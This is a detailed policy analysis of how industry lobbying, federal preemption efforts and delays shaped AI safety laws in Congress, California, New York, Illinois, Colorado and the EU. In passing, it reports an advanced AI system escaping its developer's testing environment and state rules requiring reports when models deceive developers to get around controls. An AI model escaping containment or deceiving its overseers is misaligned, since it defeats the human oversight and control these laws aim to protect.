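A group of 203 state legislators asked Congress on June 16 to take preemption out of the plan. The group was unusually evenly split, with 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that Massachusetts advocacy groups, including local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible, wrote to Trahan the next day with similar concerns. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter", and the House Democrats' AI commission said the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

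### The FRONTIER Act and the position in December 2026

Trahan and Obernolte rewrote the frontier provisions over seven weeks and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. The new bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors, and generally applicable laws.

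The change won over Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft because it considered the preemption clause too broad. *ICYMI*, from Lori Trahan's office, credits the group's criticism with helping to reshape the bill. The public record supports this reasonably well, even though sponsors have reason to flatter new supporters. The group made a specific objection in June, and the July text met it. Many others also objected, and the sponsors needed more Democratic votes, so Public Knowledge does not deserve all the credit. Still, this is better evidence of influence over wording than anything in the public record for the technology companies in 2026.

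The bill then stalled. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action beyond its referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by the middle of that month. Senate negotiators were drafting their own bill, which *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says would combine preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

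Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. For example, if federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, a state could still require a report within 24 hours, a rule the July bill would block.

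A floor would answer most of the safety groups' objections, but companies would not get the single national set of rules they have been asking for. Someone would also have to decide when a state law that is stricter in one respect and looser in another counts as more protective. Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, so a Democratic majority can't impose a floor by itself. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will outlast the election, but says a federal standard is possible.

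### Why support from industry and the White House was not enough

Preemption divides Republicans more than most issues that technology companies lobby on. Governors such as Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led the 2025 letter, and Ron DeSantis of Florida saw it as an attack on their states' authority, and some had AI laws of their own to protect. A Republican senator who would normally follow the president could therefore cite a Republican governor's opposition as a reason to break with him. Attorneys general also objected on practical grounds, because their offices would have had to stop enforcing existing laws.

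Child safety did the most to turn this unease into votes against preemption. Few voters have a view on audits of frontier models, but any legislator can imagine a campaign ad about a chatbot harming a teenager. Broad preemption put every state law on AI and child safety in doubt, so a senator could oppose it without seeming hostile to the technology. Each attempt to exempt these laws then raised new questions about what the exemption covered.

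Supporters of a national law disagree about its contents. Blackburn, who brought down the moratorium, later released her own preemption bill. She called for "one federal rulebook for AI", as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports. Her bill would impose a duty of care on developers and end Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. Large platforms would probably prefer the patchwork of state laws to her bill. Cruz has proposed letting AI companies seek relief from federal rules, while Trahan wants new federal rules.

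Congress could therefore have a majority for some national standard but not for any particular one. A light standard loses the support of Democrats and of Republicans like Blackburn, while a strict one loses the support of part of the industry and perhaps the president. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption will require a bipartisan deal regardless of what the executive branch and the courts do. The June draft was such a deal, but it drew opponents from both sides.

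### Whether repeated defeat proves weak influence

The case for weak influence is that the industry lost twice in six months on its main request, even though it had a president who agreed with it, a friendly majority in both chambers and record lobbying budgets. Transformer adds that the second defeat used up political capital by making Trump look unable to control his party.

These defeats show that the companies couldn't get a broad ban on state AI laws through a Republican Congress over the objections of Republican states. They are poor evidence about the industry's overall influence, because passing a law is much harder than blocking one. A lobby too weak to pass preemption could still be strong enough to block a federal licensing law.

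The 2025 moratorium would have suspended hundreds of state laws for a decade and offered nothing in return, yet it passed the House. Its supporters lost in the end, but few interest groups could have got such a drastic proposal into the president's most important bill.

### Whether lobbying prevented federal rules and changed the terms

A second interpretation is that the defeats matter less than Congress's failure to pass binding rules for AI developers. On this view, lobbying prevented such rules and moved the debate from whether to regulate the companies to what the states should give up in exchange.

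It is hard to establish that lobbying has kept Congress from passing strong AI laws, because no strong federal bill came close to passing and then failed after companies opposed it. Congress has also been slow to legislate on technology for decades. In April 2025, it passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, posted without the subject's consent. Meta supported the law, which fits the suspicion that Congress regulates AI only when large companies don't object, but also fits the simpler explanation that almost nobody wanted to defend such images.

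The Obernolte and Trahan draft was the best candidate for a binding law. Safety groups and unions opposed it, and they fought at least as publicly as the companies did. They had good reasons, but their opposition also helped to delay audits and incident reporting that some of them wanted. Their lobbying should be held to the same standard as the industry's in assigning blame for the lack of federal duties.

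If lobbying moved the debate toward industry terms, successive proposals should have become more favorable to companies. They went the other way.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal duties for developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Almost all laws restricting AI, for ten years, later five | None |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Many state AI laws; text never settled | None, or a narrow set |
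| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New obligations for developers in three areas | Similar duties, tiered by company size |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Duties based on the FRONTIER Act |

Part of this movement had little to do with lobbying by either side. Mythos alarmed officials who had dismissed such risks. In the week the FRONTIER Act came out, an advanced AI system escaped its developer's testing environment. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, cited the escape as a reason to pass it.

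Lobbying may help explain why the leading 2026 proposals for regulating frontier developers, in both chambers, included some limit on state law. Trahan accepted one because Obernolte wanted it, and companies had spent more than a year telling Republicans like him that they needed it. An extreme first demand may also have made a three-year override look moderate. But national laws often displace state ones, and even Carson considers preemption natural once Congress has written adequate rules, so Congress would probably have considered some limit anyway.

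The threat of preemption may have had more effect in the states than in Congress. Tennessee cut back its frontier bill after the White House intervened, and Missouri legislators worried about losing broadband money, though no federal statute required either state to act. Levy reports that lawmakers across the country had retreated from broad AI bills, but attributes this to governors who vetoed or blocked them as too hard on the industry. Some of those vetoes came before the executive order, so the order can't explain the whole retreat.

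## How state AI safety bills changed before becoming law

Lobbyists in the state capitals fought over the wording of California's and New York's frontier AI safety laws before Congress began arguing over whether to override them. Successive versions of the bills show what changed and roughly when, but not who asked for the changes.

The comparison also misses any concessions the sponsors made before the first public draft. Alex Bores, the assemblyman behind New York's RAISE Act, told Transformer (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*) that he had given the top AI companies a draft about a year earlier and a second one before introducing the bill. Some groups offered "very substantive engagement", but outsiders can't see what he changed as a result.

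### California's veto and second attempt

SB 1047, by state Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down completely, and hire outside auditors. The bill also prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused deaths or major damage, the first penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it.

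Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after fierce industry opposition. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted any law to be based on empirical evidence, and asked a group of experts for a report, which they delivered in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their report.

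The two bills differ mostly in what they require. Newsom's complaint about large models explains little of the difference, because the main duties in SB 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025, also apply only to developers of the largest models, and only if those developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It doesn't ban unsafe releases or set a minimum standard for the framework. Each company decides what to commit to in its framework, and the state can fine it for breaking those commitments.

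### The late changes to SB 53

The Assembly committee approved a stronger version of SB 53 in July 2025. By September 5, amendments had narrowed it in 13 ways that the committee's analysis lists, including these:

- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, which left out the outside specialists who test and audit models.
- Some kinds of safety incident became reportable only if they actually caused harm.
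- A requirement for independent audits, starting in 2030, disappeared.

The committee's analysis says the purpose of the changes was "to address opposition concerns". This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because it comes from an official document written before the final vote. But the analysis doesn't identify which opponents prompted which changes. San Francisco Public Press (2026) requested Wiener's correspondence with the industry and got no response from him. Legislative officials refused to release it, and state law exempts lawmakers' correspondence from disclosure.

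The most useful public clue is a joint letter written after the September 5 amendments by the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. In it, the groups thank Wiener for changing the level of detail required in the safety frameworks, so they had probably asked for that change. They also refer to a July letter in which they objected to the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.

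The groups still called the whistleblower section unnecessary and the $1 million fine excessive, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. None of these requests succeeded. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists no amended version after September 5. LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that the Senate gave final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8.

The amendments went against the groups' stated position on one important point. The groups argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size, because a small company can build a dangerous model. But the amendments raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Someone else may have asked for the higher threshold, or Wiener may have hoped that exempting more companies would reduce opposition.

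The experts' report may also explain the changes. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* says that Wiener's office revised the bill after June to "more closely align" with the report's recommendations. That could account for amendments made in July, but it doesn't fit some of the later ones. The committee noted that the deleted audits had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. The experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size.

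Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates" and said the requirements would formalize what it and many of its competitors already did. The letter is about the amended bill, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic asked for the amendments.

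Safety advocates also had influence, and SB 53 might not have existed without them. Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action formally sponsored the bill. In California, sponsorship usually means that an outside group helped to develop a bill and organize support for it.

### Three versions of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. New York governors can make their signature conditional on a chapter amendment, which is a set of changes that the legislature agrees to enact afterward. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with text taken almost entirely from SB 53. After negotiating a compromise, she signed the original bill on December 19. The state Senate passed the agreed amendment 58 to 1 in January, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026.

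The first column below follows the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the last follows the text of the amendment (New York State Senate, 2026). Hochul's office did not release the December proposal, so the middle column relies on people who described it to Lapowsky (Transformer), Dayen (*The American Prospect*) and Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*).

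| | Passed, June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing unsafe models | Banned if release would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban | No ban |
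| What developers must report | Critical harm, or an event such as theft of a model that shows an increased risk of it | Harm that has already occurred | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
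| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline but made an important change to which incidents developers must report. Suppose a hacker steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer has clear evidence that the thief wants to build a biological weapon. The June 2025 text required the developer to report the theft to the state. The amended text requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result, or if the incident meets another part of the definition.

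Some accounts overstate this change. San Francisco Public Press describes the original duty to report stolen weights as unconditional, but the June text required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Lapowsky's sources said the proposed wording required reports only after harm had occurred, but SB 53 and the final amendment both make an exception for models that use deception to get around their controls. A developer must report this behavior if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

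Penalties fell by 90 percent, though even the original amounts were small for the companies involved. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from 2 percent of revenue to 0.2 percent. In a less noticed change, the amended penalty section mentions only fines, whereas the June text also let the attorney general seek a court order against a developer. The amended section also covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must still report incidents.

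The switch from computing costs to revenue exempts well-funded companies that have trained powerful models but sell little. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The June text also covered distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. One of Lapowsky's sources said the sponsors included this provision to reach DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, and complained that dropping it "let China off the hook".

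The legislature removed two of the provisions missing from the final law, an audit requirement and a section protecting whistleblowers, before the bill reached Hochul. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes their removal to the amendment, but the bill that the legislature passed in June contains neither. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places both in earlier drafts.

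The amended law is also stricter than the June version in some respects. It defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, instead of 100 or more, and keeps the alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage. Developers must publish a report with each new model, and large ones must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

### How much New York copied from California

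San Francisco Public Press estimates that the provisions New York took from SB 53 match California's text by about 95 percent. The bill texts support this. The definitions of catastrophic risk and of a critical safety incident match almost word for word, and the ten subjects a developer's framework must address appear in the same order. Although wildfires are a more pressing issue in California, New York's legislature also copied a passage listing "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI.

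The 95 percent figure covers only the act's borrowed provisions. New York added several provisions that California doesn't have, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) credits legislators with winning them in negotiation. The most important creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and require further reporting. Large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay its costs.

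Legislators also restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The 72 hours start once a developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, so the company can't delay its report until it has finished investigating.

Smaller changes in wording may matter too. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" catastrophic risk, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" that risk. Trade associations had thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail required in California, so New York's legislators partly reversed a change the industry had welcomed.

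Lobbying's influence is harder to trace when states copy each other's laws. After California weakened its incident definition in response to opponents, other states could adopt the weaker definition as part of a ready-made law. It could reach New York without anyone lobbying for it again in Albany. Comparing the two New York texts would make the change look like Hochul's decision, when the relevant lobbying may have happened in Sacramento three months earlier.

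### The pressure on Hochul

The industry's campaign in New York began well before the December proposal. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025, according to state records reported by Transformer. From June onward, it also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the act appeared more than six million times, and some of its Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to Governor Hochul. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked her to veto the RAISE Act.

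Other companies and groups asked for something close to what she proposed. Axios reported that AI companies and startups had urged major changes and suggested that the bill more closely mirror SB 53. A representative of Tech:NYC, the main technology trade association in New York, told The New York Times the same, according to Dayen. Because these requests were specific and came before the December proposal became public, they are evidence that the industry helped choose the direction of the rewrite.

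Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had sought. According to them, the group had told legislators it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. If so, Hochul wasn't simply adopting a trade group's draft. She may have been responding to investors who wanted more than Tech:NYC did, or her staff may have found it easier to copy California's whole law than to negotiate each clause. The sources were anonymous and unhappy with the proposal, and Tech:NYC declined to comment.

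The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and before the final amendments to California's SB 53. It therefore can't have been a response to the outcome in California, although San Francisco Public Press writes that opponents of California's bill "then turned their sights on New York" and established the super PAC.

The super PAC Leading the Future released its first attack ad against Bores, who was running for Congress, in the same week as Hochul's proposal. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul. She probably already knew it was targeting Bores, which had been reported in November, but the ad came too late to explain a complete rewrite. The bill became stricter in the ten days after the ad. Fear of the super PAC may still have influenced Hochul, but the main evidence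 for that is one source's guess.

Both sides helped Hochul raise money for her 2026 reelection campaign. Bores co-hosted an event in October that brought in nearly $250,000. Ron Conway, an investor who had opposed the RAISE Act for months, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, helped her raise money in San Francisco. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had kept the bill on her desk for so long to collect from both sides.

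Hochul's spokesperson said that donations "have no impact on government decisions", but any governor's office would say this whether or not it was true. The fundraising shows that both sides had access to her at the right time, but it can't explain why she favored one of them unless the industry gave much more money or backed it with a credible threat. None of the reports says how much the industry's events raised in total.

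State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Bores, is the best witness to the negotiations. He told San Francisco Public Press that he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" while working on the amendment. But he also said that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view". Gounardes has a reason to blame powerful opponents for a compromise he accepted, although he has also praised the result as the strongest law in the country.

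### Whether consistency explains the rewrite

Hochul's stated reason was that the bill was too vague. She wrote in her approval memo that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The complaint has some merit, because the June text required developers to prevent "unreasonable risk" without defining it and counted "unauthorized use" of a model as a possible safety incident.

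Consistency with California was another good reason to change the bill. Developers can use one set of definitions and one published framework in both states, which saves work without necessarily making anyone less safe. Consistency was also more attractive because President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws the same week as Hochul's proposal, and a New York law similar to California's would give less support to the complaint about a patchwork of state rules.

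Consistency with California law accounts for the shared definitions and for replacing the RAISE Act's safety protocol with California's framework, but it does little to explain the lower fines. A higher maximum penalty in one state doesn't require a company to run a separate compliance program. The ban on unsafe releases wouldn't have conflicted with California law either, because a developer could have obeyed both by not releasing the unsafe model.

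The final law also omits the whistleblower protections that California gives AI workers. This suggests that the governor wanted more than to match California, although New York's general whistleblower law may have made a special section seem unnecessary.

Lobbying probably had some effect on the RAISE Act, most likely in lowering the penalties and removing the release ban. The evidence doesn't show that Hochul would have signed the June text without the lobbying. She might have wanted narrower definitions anyway, and the lower fines came with her decision to start from SB 53. The cut to $1 million could therefore have resulted more from lobbying in California than in New York.

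The original version of the RAISE Act did not become law, despite public support. Polls found that 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill, and San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in favor. But few voters would notice the difference between a requirement to report a stolen model and a requirement to report the deaths that followed, so Hochul could weaken the bill and still take credit for signing it.

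### Illinois restores the audits

Illinois used the same template in 2026 but added to it. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6. Dougherty (2026) reported from the ceremony that day in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, though Latham & Watkins gives the date as July 7. The bill had support from both parties and passed the state Senate 52 to 5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026).

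The Illinois law's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours, as in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies three notable additions: developers must hire independent auditors, they must meet stronger requirements for internal whistleblower reports, and local governments lose the power to regulate AI themselves. The last addition favors the companies, and California's SB 53 has a narrower version of it.

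Illinois's audit requirement is the clearest reversal of the changes in California, which deleted its own audit provision. An independent third party must audit each developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), two years earlier than the California provision would have required.

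Illinois legislators could concentrate on what to add because the other two states had already settled most of the definitions. Officials were also more worried about frontier models by the time the Senate voted in May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. Illinois's success therefore doesn't show that the industry lobbied less there. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president had failed to act because many of them were "captive to special interests", as Springfield Business Journal reported. He didn't give a similar account of who had influenced Illinois's bill, and this can't be determined from the vote totals.

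In Illinois, OpenAI supported a separate bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for some catastrophic harms if they had published safety reports, and Anthropic opposed it. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one Illinois measure, SB 315, as enacted by August 3.

Liability could matter far more to a developer than the fines that lobbyists fought over in California and New York. Victims of a catastrophe could seek billions of dollars in damages, while the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million. A company could therefore support a transparency law in good faith and still benefit if the law also protected it from lawsuits. Neither version of the RAISE Act gives that protection. Both leave developers' duties under other laws in place, although neither lets private citizens sue for violations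 of the act itself.

When industry gets a requirement removed from one state's bill, another state can still impose it, because the same developers operate in every state. California's legislature removed the independent audit requirement from SB 53, but large developers covered by the Illinois law will still have to pay for audits unless Congress overrides that law first.

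## Delay as an outcome in Colorado and the European Union

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, but no company ever had to comply with it. The legislature postponed the law once, then replaced it less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect. The European Union postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the postponement took effect six days before the first of those rules would have applied. Supporters of delay gave practical reasons in both places, some of them sound.

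### What a delay is worth

Suppose a law would make a company spend $2 million to set up a compliance program and $1 million a year to run it. A one-year delay saves the first year's running costs. The company still has to spend the $2 million, but spending it a year later is worth about $160,000 if the company can earn 8 percent on the money in the meantime.

The bigger gain is the chance that the law never takes effect in its original form. During the extra year, opponents can lobby for repeal, sue, or wait for an election or a federal law. If they have a one-in-four chance of getting the program requirement removed, the delay saves a company an expected $500,000 more in setup costs and $2.5 million in running costs over the following ten years. A company might reasonably prefer the delay to a modest amendment.

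Delay also rewards companies for not preparing. Money spent early on compliance is wasted if the law changes, and companies that waited can truthfully tell legislators that they aren't ready.

Postponement is easier to vote for than repeal, because a legislator can vote to delay a law and still claim to support it. New York's changes to the RAISE Act included a later start date, which drew much less attention than the smaller fines. Delay hurts the people a law was meant to protect, since rules that start a year later don't help someone whom a biased hiring system rejects in the meantime.

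### Colorado's law before the delay

SB 24-205 covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers and larger businesses using these systems would have had to assess risks regularly, publish information about how they used AI, and take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

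Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups had asked him to reject it. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he was comfortable signing because the law wouldn't take effect until February 1, 2026, which he said left "ample time for any improvements". The delay helped the law pass but also left 20 months to renegotiate it.

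In 2025, the law's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, negotiated a bill to soften it, then dropped the bill when business and consumer groups couldn't agree. Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress asked legislators to postpone the law until January 2027. On the next-to-last night of the session, Representative William Lindstedt tried to add the delay to an unrelated bill. Representative Brianna Titone, who had cosponsored the 2024 law, kept talking until midnight, when the bill died under the legislature's rules.

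*Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (The Sum & Substance, 2025) quotes Titone warning that if companies kept getting more time, "they're going to try to repeal the law".

### The August 2025 special session

Polis put the AI law on the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. Rodriguez told Axios, in *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025), that he now believed opponents just wanted "to kill my policy". The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora asked lawmakers to pause the law, citing jobs and the cost of implementation, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025).

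More than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's new bill, or about three for every two legislators, according to an Axios Denver analysis of state records that Simon quotes in *Colorado's AI Act*. Amazon, large health care companies and a coalition of technology executives each hired several. The count includes all lobbyists hired to work on the bill, regardless of which side their clients took, although Simon later describes them all as mobilized by the industry.

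On Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez thought he had a deal. According to Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law*, it would have simplified the law's disclosures, let consumers correct information about themselves and changed how developers and the businesses using their systems shared liability. It also included a three-month delay. By Monday morning the deal was falling apart, mostly over liability. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said the deal "fell short".

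Rodriguez blamed large technology companies, telling the Senate that "they don’t like the liability", The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Simon's account suggests that Rodriguez was also partly to blame. The bill made developers and users of AI jointly liable for violations except in some circumstances, and Rodriguez removed those exceptions during the Senate debate. He then offered to withdraw the liability provision, but by then it was too late.

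Rodriguez replaced the bill's entire text with a delay from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The bill passed the Senate 29 to 3 and the House 48 to 14, and The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that Democrats cast all but two of the votes against it. Titone had taken her name off the bill in protest.

The delay gave the companies only two months more than the failed deal would have. They also turned down a simpler law in favor of one they strongly disliked, which makes little sense unless they expected to change it before June. In May 2026 the legislature repealed most of the law's duties. Simon had argued earlier that the companies had gained almost nothing, because every duty had survived at the time and large changes would soon be practically impossible.

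### The law that replaced it

In October 2025, Polis convened a group to negotiate a replacement, on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) lists the group's members as representatives of consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capitalists. They unanimously supported a draft released on March 17, 2026. The bill introduced on May 1 was virtually identical to that draft, with one exception, according to Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026).

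Polis signed the bill, SB 26-189, on May 14. It drops the duty to take reasonable steps against discrimination and the requirement to assess risks. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) sets out what companies must do instead:

- tell people before using automated technology that materially influences a decision about them;
- explain the technology's role within 30 days if the decision goes against the person;
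- let that person request the personal data used and a meaningful human review.

The state's ordinary discrimination law still applies. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before seeking penalties. The group's draft had allowed 90 days with no expiry, and Rodriguez called that version a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, almost exactly the date officials had requested in May 2025. The companies therefore got the full delay that Titone had blocked, as well as a much less demanding law.

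A lawsuit could delay enforcement further. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. A federal court suspended enforcement on April 27 at the request of xAI, the department and Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for an injunction, and that the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court decides on that request. The same terms apply to rules for a replacement law.

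Business groups were still asking for more time in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that duties under the rules should begin at least twelve months after the state publishes the final version. If the state published it in late December, companies would have until the end of 2027, nearly two years after the original start date. Consumer groups including EPIC were pressing for stronger rules at the same time. On November 20, IAPP still gave January 1 as the start date.

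### Lobbying and the other explanations in Colorado

The evidence that lobbying shaped the replacement is stronger than the evidence that it caused the 2025 delay, because a participant identified both the provision at issue and the people who wanted it removed. Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, wanted to restore the risk assessments and named venture capitalists and startups as their strongest opponents, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). He gave way because restoring them could have broken the agreement. He also told a committee that "massive amounts of money" had doomed the 2024 law, but he had reason to say so because he was explaining why he was repealing his own law.

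Consumer advocates also contributed to the result. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition testified for the new bill (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Only eight legislators, all Republicans, voted against it. But by then the attorney general couldn't enforce the old law, so the groups' support doesn't show that they preferred the new one to an enforceable version of SB 24-205.

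Federal pressure is another plausible cause. Rodriguez said the bill reflected the Trump administration's decision to take a different direction on AI. Trump had specifically criticized Colorado's law in a December 2025 executive order, three months before the group finished its draft. The xAI lawsuit came after the draft, so it can explain the urgency in May but not the draft's contents. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's May 2026 agreement to delay its AI law among the concerns behind the group's creation, but Polis had created the group seven months before that agreement.

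The state budget is a weak explanation for the August delay. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports that Colorado's budget director estimated the law would cost the state $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and that Polis said it could be as much as $6 million. Even $6 million is less than 1 percent of the $750 million budget gap. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) found that postponing the law would have no effect on state spending, but that finding rests partly on an assumption that agencies already had the money they needed, so it doesn't show that compliance was free.

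The same document better supports the complaint that the law was unclear. State agencies disagreed about which of their own systems it covered. The courts, for example, decided it applied to software that scores the risk posed by people on probation. The courts asked for seven additional staff and got half a position.

However, changing the start date didn't make any duty clearer. The 2024 law allowed the attorney general to write rules explaining it but didn't require them, and in April 2026 Weiser told the court that he would wait to write them until the legislative session ended. Waiting for possible amendments left companies without guidance, which was a reason to want more time.

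### The European postponement

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The act bans a few uses of AI and, among those it permits, imposes the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed amending the act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on the AI amendments in May 2026. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

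The table compares the new dates, as given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, with Colorado's.

| Rules | Original start | Current start | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado, AI in consequential decisions | February 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027, under a narrower law | 11 months |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| EU, high-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

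Under the 2024 act, the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. Some summaries, including SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, give August 2026 as the original date for all the high-risk rules.

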